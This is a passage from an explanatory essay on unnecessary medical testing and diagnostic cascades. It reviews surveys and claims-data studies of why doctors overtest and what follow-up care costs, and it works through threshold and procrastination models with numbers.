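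Echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, was both underused and overused. Doctors failed to order it for 54% to 89% of patients with heart failure, who should have had it to confirm the diagnosis. Rates of overuse were 77% in a Dutch study and 92% in a British one, and a typical unnecessary scan was a routine check before surgery in someone with no sign of heart disease. Rates for other tests varied widely by place. Overuse of urine cultures for simple infections ranged from 36% in Spain to 77% in one American study. Imaging rates for ordinary low back pain, a standard example of waste, were below 25% in all but two of 18 measurements.

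O'Sullivan and colleagues declined to calculate an overall rate, because the tests that researchers happen to have studied don't represent all testing. Zhi, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, did calculate one for laboratory tests, and found average overuse of 20.6% and underuse of 44.8%. Overuse is a share of the tests doctors ordered, while underuse is a share of the tests they should have ordered. If both averages held in one hospital, about 206 of every 1,000 tests ordered would be unnecessary, and about 640 necessary tests would not have been ordered. This estimate is rough, because Zhi and colleagues found only a fifth as many studies of underuse as of overuse. But even the lower end of their confidence interval for underuse, 33.8%, implies more missing tests than unnecessary ones.

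Newer estimates of waste also vary. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20% to 50% of all imaging is unnecessary. In one academic hospital, 26% of elective outpatient scans did not meet evidence-based criteria, and those scans were 3.5 times as likely to be negative as the others. At the Mayo Clinic, the figure for thyroid ultrasounds between 2017 and 2021 was 7.6%.

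Some researchers look instead at what happened after the test. *Do Laboratory Blood Tests Change Medical Care in Patients Hospitalized* cites an Australian hospital department where 28.6% of the tests on admission and 69.3% of the follow-up tests contributed nothing meaningful to the patient's care. One would expect this gap if doctors were repeating tests that could no longer change their decisions, but the method exaggerates waste. Suppose the doctor in the worked example tests 1,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of disease. The doctor would not have treated them without a test, so the 860 negative results change nothing, and an auditor would call 86% of the tests useless. Yet testing the whole group brings a net gain of 290 units because it finds 45 sick patients.

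For the same reason, a normal result doesn't show that a test was unnecessary. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A negative troponin test in a patient with a suspected heart attack is an important finding. Whether a test was appropriate depends on what the doctor could reasonably expect beforehand, and according to *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care*, it may be impossible to tell for an individual patient, even afterwards.

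### Discomfort with uncertainty

Dislike of uncertainty is one of the most common reasons doctors give for ordering unnecessary tests. *Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020), a review of 65 articles, cites a 2017 survey by the ABIM (American Board of Internal Medicine) Foundation. In that survey, 84% of doctors gave a desire to reduce uncertainty as a reason for ordering low-value tests, and 78% said they did it "just to be safe".

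Another survey in the review is closer to the threshold model. Egerton-Warburton and colleagues questioned 1,029 emergency physicians and compared the probability of disease at which they would start testing with a threshold calculated from the test's accuracy and the danger of the disease. More than half would test well below that threshold, which was attributed to discomfort with diagnostic uncertainty.

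In a 2018 survey at an emergency medicine conference, most respondents were not comfortable sending patients with chest pain home after tests had found no sign of a heart attack, even when the risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days was very low. In a letter about the survey, Grock, Celedon and Hsiao point out that the American College of Emergency Physicians published a guideline later that year accepting a risk of 1% to 2%.

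*Emotional Analgesia and the Decline of Rational Decision Making in Emergency* (Stewart, 2025) argues that such tests relieve the doctor's discomfort, and that this relief strengthens the habit of ordering them. Doctors learn to tolerate uncertainty by sitting with it, and a quick blood test for inflammation takes that experience away. The argument is plausible, but the paper is an opinion piece.

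In a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the doctors most troubled by uncertainty ordered fewer of several common tests than those least troubled by it, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort were the main cause of unnecessary testing. For *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (2022), Begin, Hidrue and colleagues asked 217 primary care physicians how far they agreed with the statement "I find the uncertainty involved in patient care disconcerting", and linked their answers to billing records for about 117,000 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the 62 most troubled doctors had 34% lower odds of ordering a blood count and 33% lower odds of ordering thyroid tests than the 96 least troubled. Their odds of ordering liver and basic metabolic tests were also lower. There was no clear difference for cholesterol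 tests or expensive scans.

This finding undermines the simple explanation that doctors test more when they are uneasy with uncertainty. It doesn't refute the surveys, because Begin and colleagues measured all testing and could not say which tests were unnecessary. They also measured tolerance with a single question, and the uncomfortable doctors had younger patients, a difference that statistical adjustment may not remove completely. Begin and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting results, and that some doctors may deal with uncertainty by suppressing it and settling on a diagnosis too early. The same discomfort could then lead one doctor to overtest and another to undertest. The surveys record how doctors explain their unnecessary tests, not how doctors who order many differ from doctors who order few.

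Other evidence that discomfort with uncertainty leads to overtesting is weaker than it seems. Waite and colleagues cite a finding that doctors who order many low-value scans for back pain also order many for headaches, and take this as a sign of discomfort with uncertainty. Habit or a financial interest in scans would produce the same pattern. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) gave 127 physiotherapists three simulated patients with back pain. In the easy case, those who disliked uncertainty and asked for extra test results chose less suitable treatment. But only five of the 127 asked for any results in that case, and the effect did not appear in the two harder cases, where uncertainty ought to matter more.

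### Mistakes, habits and pressure

Some overtesting comes from misunderstanding what a test can do. Lam and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 412 primary care physicians were more likely to recommend a screening test when the evidence showed better five-year survival than when it showed fewer deaths. Survival figures are misleading here because a patient whose cancer is found two years earlier lives two years longer after diagnosis even if the date of death doesn't change.

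Habit may matter as much as any belief. *Clinical chemistry laboratory test overuse in a cardiology clinic* cites a survey of hospital clinicians in which habit was the strongest reason for ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors also order tests because they expect a colleague to want them. In one study that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 89.6% of physicians would follow a specialist's recommendation to order a screening test they would not otherwise have chosen.

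Patients also press doctors for tests. For *Dilemmas of medical overuse in general practice* (2019), Opdal, Meland and Hjörleifsson ran four focus groups with 28 Norwegian general practitioners. One doctor described a patient with a chronic disease who had already been thoroughly investigated but wanted a head scan and two more internal examinations, and threatened to go elsewhere. He gave in, although he knew the tests were futile. Two studies in the review by Lam and colleagues found that patients who got on well with their doctor were less likely to demand unnecessary tests.

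A few of the Norwegian doctors, mostly trainees, rejected the idea of overtesting. One said that for him there was "no such thing". They told stories of harmless-looking symptoms that turned out to be deadly, such as a cough caused by a blood clot in the lung. In the threshold model's terms, these doctors set the harm of a test at zero, so they never have a reason to stop testing.

### Payment and fear of lawsuits

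Money affects how often doctors order tests. Lam and colleagues report that Australian general practitioners, who earn a fee for each service, were more likely to order a blood test for prostate cancer than British ones, who don't. Doctors who own imaging equipment order more scans, and their patients do about as well as other doctors' patients. The effect isn't inevitable. The general practitioners in one study refused a payment for keeping a register of patients with mildly reduced kidney function because they thought it would create "an illness that doesn't exist".

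Fear of litigation was the most common reason, appearing in 34 of the 65 articles. Lam and colleagues cite a survey of American emergency physicians in which 97% reported ordering advanced scans they thought unnecessary because they feared a lawsuit or missing an unlikely diagnosis. Waite and colleagues cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans to protect themselves, and these scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients concerned. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), emergency physicians said they would not have admitted 29% of patients with a possible heart attack if missing 1% to 2% of cases had been acceptable.

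All of this depends on what doctors say about their own motives, and they may find it easier to blame lawyers than themselves. Several studies in the review by Lam and colleagues concluded that fear of malpractice was not a major reason for ordering tests.

The worked example shows that we should expect payment and fear to distort testing in different ways. Each row of the table changes one number in the calculation and keeps the patient and the test the same.

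| What the doctor weighs | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's interests only | 1.5% | 49% |
| A missed illness counts double | 0.7% | 33% |
| The test is free of cost and harm | 1.2% | 50% |
| A fee outweighs the test's harm by 0.05 units | 0.6% | 53% |

A doctor who fears missing an illness moves the whole testing zone down, testing more people who are probably well but also treating more people without testing them. A doctor who earns a fee for each test tests more at both ends of the zone. If the fee outweighed the test's harm by 0.1 units, a tenth of the harm of a needless treatment, the testing threshold would fall to zero and the doctor would gain by testing every healthy person. Extra tests on patients who are almost certainly sick therefore suggest that the motive is payment or habit more than fear.

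### Information people want but don't need

Laboratory experiments suggest that part of the problem is not specific to medicine. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer was about to expire, but for $5 they could keep it open for two more days. Among students told that they had passed, 54% bought the holiday and 30% paid the $5, and among those told that they had failed, the figures were 57% and 31%. A third group did not know the result but would learn it before the extended offer ran out. Only 32% of them bought the holiday, and 61% paid to wait.

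Nearly the same share of students bought the holiday whether they had passed or failed, but twice as many paid to wait when they didn't know the result as when they knew it. Tversky and Shafir attribute this to people wanting a reason for their choice. A student who has passed goes to Hawaii to celebrate and one who has failed goes to recover, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

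The percentages don't prove that every student who paid wasted money. Each student saw only one version, so some may have wanted the holiday only after passing and others only after failing, and for them the result would have been worth $5. Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2021 with 890 participants and again found that people paid to wait, although a companion experiment on gambles did not replicate.

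In *Choice Under Conflict*, also from 1992, Tversky and Shafir showed that a second good option can have a similar effect. When a shop offered one popular CD player at a bargain price, 34% of people preferred to wait and learn more. When it also offered a better model at a good price, 46% preferred to wait.

Waiting for useless information can distort a decision, because people don't ignore the information once they have it. Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir showed this in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998). In one problem, participants played a loan officer considering a mortgage for a recent graduate with a good job and a sound credit history. One group learned that the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, and about seven in ten turned him down. The other group learned that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait to find out which. Those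 who waited learned that it was $5,000. Only about one in five of the second group turned him down. Both groups ended with the same facts, but the second group saw the $5,000 debt as good news because it might have been $25,000.

In *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information* (2001), Donald Redelmeier, Shafir and Philip Aujla looked for the same effect in clinicians by sending medical scenarios to 1,206 dialysis nurses, urologists and academic physicians. Of the nurses who read that they were a suitable match to donate a kidney, 44% were willing to donate, compared with 65% of those who first had to decide whether to take a compatibility test and then learned that they were suitable. The researchers found similar differences among urologists considering surgery for prostate cancer and physicians treating chest pain. All of these were answers to written scenarios, so the size of the effect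 in practice is unknown.

These results complicate the principle that a test is justified if it could change the decision. A doctor who waits for a result may give it more weight because of the wait, and so change a treatment that the same result would not have changed had it been in the file from the start. An auditor who counted only changes in treatment would record that test as useful.

### Always deciding tomorrow

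A person can also put off a decision without expecting to learn anything. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), explain how the delay can go on indefinitely even when the person intends to act. They assume that people slightly favor the present, multiplying all future costs and benefits by a number β a little below 1.

Suppose that β is 0.9, a difficult decision takes 50 units of effort and unpleasantness on the day it is made, and each day of delay loses 3 units. Deciding today means losing 50 units. Deciding tomorrow means losing 53 units in total, but because that loss is in the future, it feels like 0.9 × 53 = 47.7. So the person plans to decide tomorrow. Today that plan looks firm, because waiting until the day after would feel like 0.9 × 56 = 50.4. But when tomorrow arrives, the 50 units are immediate again, another day's delay again feels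 like 47.7, and the person puts the decision off once more. After 100 days, the person has lost 300 units to avoid losing 50.

In general, the person delays whenever

(1 − β) × c > β × d,

where c is the immediate cost of deciding and d is the loss from one day's delay. With β at 0.9, any daily loss below a ninth of the cost of deciding is small enough. The trap therefore needs a harm that builds up slowly. If a patient is bleeding, d is large and the doctor acts.

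People delay endlessly when they wrongly predict, each time, that they will be less reluctant tomorrow. Someone who knows about their own bias expects to be just as reluctant tomorrow. They might accept one day's delay, at 47.7, but not two, at 50.4, so they decide within a day or so.

*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2001) shows that adding a better option can make matters worse. Suppose that a quick, adequate decision costs 10 units and brings 2 a day from then on. Waiting until tomorrow feels like a cost of 0.9 × (10 + 2) = 10.8, so the person decides today. Now suppose the person could instead do a thorough review that costs 50 and brings 3 a day, but can't do both. Over a year the review is clearly better, so the person gives up the quick decision and plans to start the review tomorrow. As calculated earlier, the person then puts the review off again each day.

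Testing is a close parallel, because telling a patient bad news or taking responsibility for a risky treatment is unpleasant today, while ordering one more test is easy and looks like progress. The official who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to decide, whereas the person in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model would gain by deciding and knows it. They argue mathematically that a small bias can cause unlimited delay, but they don't establish how many doctors or officials have that bias, and none of the themes in the review by Lam and colleagues corresponds to it.

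### Whether testing reassures

A test that can't affect treatment might still be worth doing if it calmed the patient. Waite and colleagues cite interviews in which patients wanted scans for peace of mind, even when they doubted the result would affect their care. Australian general practitioners also gave reassurance as a reason for ordering scans.

Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton's 2013 meta-analysis covered 14 randomised trials of testing in patients whose symptoms were unlikely to mean serious illness. According to Waite and colleagues' summary, testing did very little to reduce patients' worry, anxiety or symptoms, either in the first three months or later. It may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor, by one visit for every 16 to 26 patients tested. At $250 to $500 a test, it would cost between $4,000 and $13,000 to prevent one visit, which costs about $100.

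These are averages over trials of low-risk patients, so some individuals may well have felt better. But the finding weakens the case for ordering a test to reassure a worried patient, and the Norwegian doctors had seen tests have the opposite effect. One kept ordering scans for a woman whose real problem, as both of them knew, was anxiety, and the scans made her more anxious and led her to expect more. Another doctor refused a second brain scan and told the patient she would have to live with the uncertainty. The patient later recalled that her boyfriend had agreed with the doctor.

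In *Our Stubborn Quest for Diagnostic Certainty* (1989), Kassirer, who had helped devise the threshold model, argued that doctors were wrong to pursue certainty. "Absolute certainty in diagnosis is unattainable", he wrote, however many tests a doctor performs. He thought doctors should reduce uncertainty only until they could choose the best treatment, and then stop. *Tolerance of Uncertainty and the Practice of Emergency Medicine*, by Platts-Mills, Nagurney and Melnick, makes the same point about modern technology, noting that some doubt remains even after a biopsy or a CT scan.

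Kassirer's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the right time to stop testing can come while the doctor is still very unsure. Suppose the only test in the worked example is unpleasant and invasive, with a harm of 0.3 units. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, treating at once brings an average gain of 4 units, while testing first brings 3.9, even if the doctor can repeat the test as often as necessary and its errors are independent. The doctor should treat this patient without another test, even though the patient is as likely to be well as sick.

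## How one medical test leads to the next

An unnecessary test can do harm beyond its own cost and discomfort, because the result may raise a new question, which leads the doctor to order a second test, and that test may raise another. A diagnostic cascade is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that can follow from one test result. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, credit the term to Mold and Stein's *The Cascade Effect in the Clinical Care of Patients* (1986). The word suggests a sequence that nobody can reverse once it has begun.

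WHYY's *When routine medical tests trigger a cascade of costly, unnecessary care* describes a man who came to a Veterans Affairs clinic in Denver in 2012 with a painful hernia near his stomach. He needed surgery straight away, but another doctor had already ordered a chest X-ray, which was routine in such cases despite decades of evidence that it was unnecessary. The X-ray showed a mass in his lung. Meredith Niess, his trainee doctor, knew it was probably a shadow or a cluster of blood vessels, but the patient thought he had cancer. A CT scan found nothing wrong with the lung but showed something suspicious in an adrenal gland, above one of his kidneys. A second CT scan cleared him for surgery, six months after he had come for help.

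### Why each step looks reasonable

After the X-ray, the doctors had to decide whether the man had lung cancer as well as when to operate on his hernia. Lung cancer has its own probability and its own benefit and harm from treatment, and therefore its own middle zone.

*How Should We Manage Incidentalomas?*, an editorial for family doctors, puts the chance that an incidental finding on a scan is a deadly cancer at less than 1%. Suppose it is 0.5%, and the follow-up test is right nine times in ten and does slight harm (R = 0.02), as in the worked example. Because the disease is deadly, suppose also that treatment helps a sick patient 50 times as much as it harms a healthy one (B = 50, H = 1). The middle zone then runs from 0.27% to 15%, so the doctor should test. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.06%, and testing ends. A positive result raises it to 4.3%, still in the middle zone,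 so the doctor should test again. Of 1,000 people with such a finding, 104 would go on to a second test, and four or five of them would have cancer.

The doctor makes no mistake at any step of this chain. If the numbers are right, following up the finding does more good than harm, even if the first X-ray was pointless. A series of sensible steps can do harm overall only if the doctor has left something out of the calculation.

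One likely omission is that chance tends to reveal the less dangerous cancers. A slow-growing tumour may sit in the body for years without causing symptoms, so a scan done for another reason is more likely to catch it than a fast-growing one. Davenport (2023), in *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care*, argues that the known biases of screening, including this tendency to detect low-risk disease, help predict what happens when doctors find disease by accident. Suppose only one in ten of the cancers would ever have hurt the patient, and treating the other nine does as much harm as treating a healthy person. The average benefit of treatment then falls from 50 to 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1, and the testing threshold rises to 3.2%. A finding with a 0.5% chance of being cancer is now not worth following up, even if the doctor can repeat the test as often as necessary.

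But if the doctor does follow it up and the result is positive, the probability rises to 4.3%, above the new threshold. Another test is now the right choice, even for a doctor who knows that most of these cancers are harmless. In this example the doctor should have stopped before the first follow-up test, but after a positive result, stopping is no longer the right choice. Advisory Board (2020), a health care research firm, quotes Ganguli on the same difficulty: "once that result is there, it is hard to look away".

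Doctors are also likely to overlook the effect of further testing on the patient's original problem. A doctor deciding whether to scan a lung may count the radiation and expense of the scan but not the extra weeks the patient spends with an untreated hernia. Even with the more favourable numbers (B = 50), following up the finding is worth only about 0.2 units per patient, a fifth of the harm of a needless treatment. If the delay does more harm than that, the surgeon should operate first.

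### How many tests follow from one

Doctors often order blood tests in batches, and a healthy person who has enough tests will probably have an abnormal result. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person has 20 such tests and the results are independent, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Among 100 such people there would be about 100 abnormal results. In practice, results are often correlated, because one unusual feature of a person's blood can affect several tests. Fewer than 64 people will then have an abnormal result, but some of them will have several, and the total will still be about 100.

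The length of a cascade depends on how many further tests each test brings. If every test leads on average to m more, and each of those to m more again, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m).

If each test leads to m further tests on average, an m of 0.5 gives two tests in all, 0.8 gives five, and 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

For some kinds of scan, m, the average number of further scans each scan leads to, could plausibly come close to 0.8. CancerNetwork's *Handling incidental findings* reports a study by Orme and colleagues in which radiologists noted incidental findings in 567 (40%) of 1,426 people who had scans as research volunteers. If each finding led to two more scans, and those were just as likely to turn up something new, m would be 0.8.

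Suppose each test has an 80% chance of leading to exactly one more. Patients would then have five tests on average, but the number would vary widely. A fifth would stop after the first test, and 11% would have more than ten.

### Counting only the extra tests

Researchers have studied how long cascades are in practice by comparing people who had an unnecessary test with similar people who did not. They need the comparison group because many of the visits and tests that follow an unnecessary test would have happened anyway.

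Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, studied patients who had cataract surgery, a safe and common eye operation. Some doctors order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before the operation, although routine testing beforehand does not improve its results. In earlier studies of healthy surgical patients, up to 43% of ECGs looked abnormal. Ganguli and colleagues used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, for 110,183 patients aged 66 or over with no recorded heart disease. Of these, 12,408 had an ECG before surgery and 97,775 had no heart test. The researchers counted the heart tests, treatments, cardiologist visits and hospital stays within a 90-day period that could plausibly follow from an ECG.

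Of the patients who had an ECG, 15.9% had at least one such event. These are only potential consequences of the ECG, because older people often see cardiologists anyway. The ECG group had 50.4 events per 100 patients, and the comparison group had 37.0. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar differences, the excess attributable to the ECG was 10.9 events per 100 patients. It falls to 5.1 if heart tests shortly before the operation were part of the preparation for surgery and unrelated to the first ECG.

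Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, applied the same method to Medicare's annual wellness visit. They chose 75,275 people with no symptom or condition that would justify any of three routine tests (an ECG, a urine test and a blood test for thyroid problems). Of these people, 18.6% had at least one of the tests anyway, and 23.7% of that group had a potential cascade event within about three months. Again, the number of events attributable to the tests is much smaller.

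| Test | People tested | Later events per 100 tested | Later events per 100 not tested | Attributable events per 100, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery | 12,408 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 10.9 (5.1 on the stricter count) |
| ECG at a wellness visit | 5,421 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 6.1 |
| Urine test at a wellness visit | 7,515 | 29.8 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Thyroid test at a wellness visit | 6,534 | 9.0 | 8.8 | −1.0 |

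The thyroid test did not lead to a cascade, so some unnecessary tests are followed by no further care. The tested group had one fewer thyroid-related event per hundred patients than the untested group. A blood test is unlikely to have prevented those events, so the groups probably differed in some way that the adjustment missed. An error of that size would be too small to account for the results for ECGs and urine tests.

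In the cataract study, 100 ECGs led to about 8 extra tests, or 1.08 tests per ECG, counting the ECG itself. Setting 1/(1 − m) equal to 1.08 gives an m of about 0.07, far below 0.8. Most ECGs therefore lead to few or no further tests. But some patients have long cascades. Of those with any potential event, a quarter had four or more. The 90-day limit also leaves out later events, and the Denver patient's cascade lasted twice that long.

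### What the cascades cost

In the cataract study, Ganguli and colleagues estimated that Medicare paid $3.3 million a year for the ECGs and about ten times as much, $35.0 million, for the cascades that followed. They based the cascade estimate on an extra $565 per patient spent on events that could follow from an ECG.

That estimate may be too high. Spread over 10.9 extra events per 100 patients, $565 per patient comes to about $5,200 per event, although most of the events were tests and visits. The standard deviation of costs was also eight times the average, so a few very expensive patients had a large influence. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that cascades may have spread into other kinds of care, or that the patients with ECGs had medical needs that the claims did not record. If they were sicker, the ECG did not cause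 all of the $565 in extra spending.

The tenfold ratio does not hold for the wellness visits. An ECG at these visits cost about $23 and its cascade added $9.62 per patient, while a urine test cost about $4 and its cascade added $7.46. Ganguli and colleagues left hospital stays out of their main total and capped the highest costs, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the cataract study. They separately estimated that hospital costs were $41 higher per patient among those who had any of the three tests, but the confidence interval ran from −$50 to $132, so it is unclear whether there was any increase.

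Costs can be higher for younger patients with private insurance. The Lown Institute's *Imaging overuse* describes a later study by Ganguli and colleagues of about 6,000 members of a Massachusetts insurance plan who had an inappropriate X-ray or MRI for low back pain. Six months later, compared with similar people who had no imaging, those who had an MRI were 14 percentage points more likely to have had a cascade event, and those who had an X-ray were 9 points more likely. Cascade spending was $1,050 higher after an MRI, and patients' own payments were $298 higher. But people in severe pain are probably more likely to get a scan and to come back for treatment, and the comparison may not have fully adjusted for that.

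### The Ontario comparison

In *Association of Low-Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use and Clinical Outcomes* (2020), Bouck, Calzavara and colleagues studied healthy people in Ontario, Canada, who had an annual check-up between 2012 and 2016. They looked at chest X-rays, ECGs and Pap tests (which check for early signs of cervical cancer) in people for whom guidelines advised against the test. They paired each tested person with an untested person similar in age, sex, neighbourhood and type of doctor, which gave 21,766 pairs for X-rays, 122,843 for ECGs and 14,597 for Pap tests.

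Within 90 days of an ECG, 7.1% of patients had an ultrasound scan of the heart, compared with 1.6% of patients without an ECG. Patients who had an ECG were also more likely to have an exercise or other stress test of the heart (5.8% compared with 1.4%) and to visit a cardiologist (2.7% compared with 0.8%). After a chest X-ray, 2.9% of patients had a CT scan of the chest or abdomen, compared with 0.9% of patients without an X-ray. The difference was largest for Pap tests, with 56% of the tested women having another within 180 days, compared with 3.4% of the others. Only 1% went on to a colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, so few of the repeat tests can have found anything worrying.

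Deaths in the following year help show how well the pairing worked. Of the people who had a chest X-ray, 0.21% died, compared with 0.11% of those who did not. The X-ray itself is unlikely to have doubled the risk, and there were more extra deaths than extra lung operations. More likely, doctors ordered X-rays for some people who already seemed unwell. Women who had a Pap test were less likely to die than those who did not (0.26% compared with 0.45%), probably because healthier women had the test. The pairing left the groups unequal in both comparisons. Death rates in the ECG comparison were almost the same (0.14% and 0.15%), so its results are the most trustworthy of the three.

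### What insurance claims cannot show

A claim records which service a doctor provided, but not why the doctor ordered it or what the doctor found. If a patient mentioned chest pain and nobody wrote it down, a justified ECG would look unnecessary. Claims also omit the patient's anxiety and time, and the cataract study could not count new prescriptions or complications from follow-up tests. The study included only patients who had surgery within 90 days of their eye measurements, so it missed anyone, like the man in Denver, whose operation a cascade delayed for longer.

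Claims data also don't show whether a cascade was useless or found a serious illness in time. Either could appear as an ECG followed by a stress test and a visit to a cardiologist. Ganguli and colleagues did not separate valuable follow-up care from the rest, and they note that some of it may have improved patients' health. In Ontario, 0.25% of patients who had ECGs later had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 0.16% of those who did not. Some of the patients with ECGs may have needed the procedure. Bouck and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths within a year, but a year may be too short to show a benefit.

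Studies that follow up incidental findings directly are better evidence on this point. *A Just Standard*, a paper on the ethics of brain imaging research, describes how researchers at the UK Biobank, a large British health study, compared two ways to look for incidental findings in the scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers. When a radiologist reviewed every scan, 179 people had findings, and 21 of them received a serious diagnosis, such as a tumour, after follow-up. When radiographers, who take the scans, passed on only those that worried them, radiologists confirmed findings in 18 people, five of whom had a serious diagnosis. The second method missed 16 of the 21 serious cases but reduced false alarms from 158 to 13.

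Full review therefore led to roughly nine extra false alarms for each extra serious diagnosis. By the logic of the treatment threshold, it was worth doing only if the average benefit of an early diagnosis was more than nine times the average harm of a false alarm. Many volunteers, mostly those whose findings turned out not to be serious, said the experience had hurt their emotional well-being, finances or daily life.

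A serious diagnosis also does not always benefit the patient. Of the 567 research volunteers with incidental findings in Orme's study, 35 had treatment for them over the next three years. Six of these clearly benefited, about 1% of everyone with a finding, and three were worse off. Doctors may monitor other findings for years, so a three-year count can miss later benefits and harms.

### What doctors say about their own cascades

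Ganguli and colleagues surveyed American general internists, doctors who treat adults, about cascades after incidental findings. They received 376 usable replies, a response rate of 44.7%, and weighted them to represent the national membership of the American College of Physicians. Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen a cascade. At least one had found something important and treatable for 90.9% of them, and at least one had not for 94.4%. But 31.1% saw fruitless cascades at least once a month, while 14.8% saw useful ones that often.

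Most of the doctors reported that cascades had harmed their patients. Psychological harm was the most common kind (68.4%), followed by the burden of treatment (65.4%) and financial strain (57.5%), while 15.6% reported physical harm. Among the doctors' most recent cascades, harm to the patient or the doctor was nearly as common when the cascade found something important (81.8%) as when it did not (86.5%). Ganguli and colleagues warn that doctors may remember dramatic cases better than dull ones, which would inflate the reports of both harm and important discoveries.

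In the published survey, doctors who had followed up their most recent incidental finding could choose several reasons for doing so. Of these doctors, 59.1% said the finding seemed clinically important, and the other 40.9% gave only other reasons. The widely repeated claim that 41% of doctors had continued a cascade despite doubting the next step is stronger than the survey supports. WHYY reports that these doctors "believed the next test was not important for medical reasons", and Advisory Board writes that almost 50% thought their latest cascade had not required the further testing.

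About four in ten doctors did not list clinical importance as a reason, but some of them may have thought the test was important. A doctor who orders a scan because a specialist advised it, for example, may assume that the specialist had a good medical reason. Still, the other reasons suggest that many cascades continue under pressure. Among all the doctors who had followed up a finding, 43.7% cited the norms of their practice or community, 30.8% feared a lawsuit, 20.1% said the patient had asked, and 19.5% were following another physician's advice. More than half of the doctors (53.2%) knew of no guideline for the finding they faced.

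Cascades can make doctors more or less likely to repeat the initial test. About a third (33.5%) said that a cascade with an important result had made them more likely to order the same test again, while 31.4% said that a fruitless one had made them less likely to. For many doctors, finding one cancer by chance is a reason to keep ordering the test, even if most of the cascades they see find nothing important.

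## Watchful waiting without an end date

Some cascades end with neither a diagnosis nor an all-clear. A scan shows something that is probably harmless, no further test can settle the question today, and the doctor asks the patient to come back in a year. Watchful waiting means leaving a condition untreated and observing it. Active surveillance is a stricter form, with scheduled tests and stated triggers for treatment. Both can spare patients a needless operation, but patients may get the same advice at every visit.

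### Time as a test

Waiting provides evidence of its own if dangerous lesions soon reveal themselves. Suppose a lesion has a 5% chance of being a dangerous type. Dangerous lesions start to grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means that 39% of them do so within one year and 63% within two. Harmless lesions never change. After t years without growth, the odds that the lesion is dangerous are

(1/19) × e^(−0.5t).

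The probability falls to 3.1% after one year and 1.9% after two. After about two and a half years it drops below 1.5%, the testing threshold in the worked example, and the doctor can stop looking. A quiet period therefore works like a negative test result, but more slowly. In the worked example, a single negative result lowers the odds ninefold, and a quiet period takes 4.4 years to do the same.

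If dangerous lesions became apparent at a rate of only 0.1 a year, the same fall to 1.5% would take more than twelve years. Waiting also helps the patient only if treatment still works once the lesion has grown. When the first visible sign is a cancer that has already spread, waiting correctly identifies the lesion as dangerous, but too late to help the patient.

### When every year is the same

Now suppose there is only one type of lesion, and each has a 0.5% chance of turning into cancer every year, however long it has been stable. After ten stable years, the chance for the eleventh is still 0.5%, so the stable years don't help the doctor predict what comes next.

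In the earlier example of a possible cancer found by accident, with B = 50 and the same test, a yearly scan gains 0.005 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.225 units by finding cancers. It loses about 0.1 through false alarms and 0.02 for the scan itself, which leaves a net gain of about 0.105. The calculation is the same every year, so a doctor who is right to scan this year will be right to scan next year. The stopping lines that end a series of tests don't end the scans, because a normal scan moves the patient no closer to either line.

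Only a change in the patient can end such a series. Someone likely to die of heart disease in three years gains little from finding a cancer early, so B falls with age and illness. In this example, the scan stops being worthwhile when B falls below about 27, roughly half its starting value.

A doctor cannot tell from one patient's record whether a few lesions are dangerous and the rest harmless, or whether all carry the same yearly risk. Five quiet years have a probability of about 95% in the first case and about 98% in the second. After those five years, the chance of trouble in the next year is 0.17% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. With the numbers above, a scan is worth doing if that chance exceeds about 0.27%, so the doctor should stop scanning in the first case and continue in the second. Only studies that follow thousands of patients for many years can show which description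 is right.

### Pancreatic cysts and their guidelines

Doctors have argued about this for pancreatic cysts more than for most conditions. They usually find these pockets of fluid in the pancreas on scans done for another reason. *The Landmark Series* (Pollini, Wong and Maker, 2023) describes a German population study in which sensitive MRI scans found cysts, most under 5 millimetres across, in 49% of people. Many cysts are branch-duct intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasms (IPMNs), which are mucus-producing growths in a side branch of the pancreatic duct. A few of these growths become cancer.

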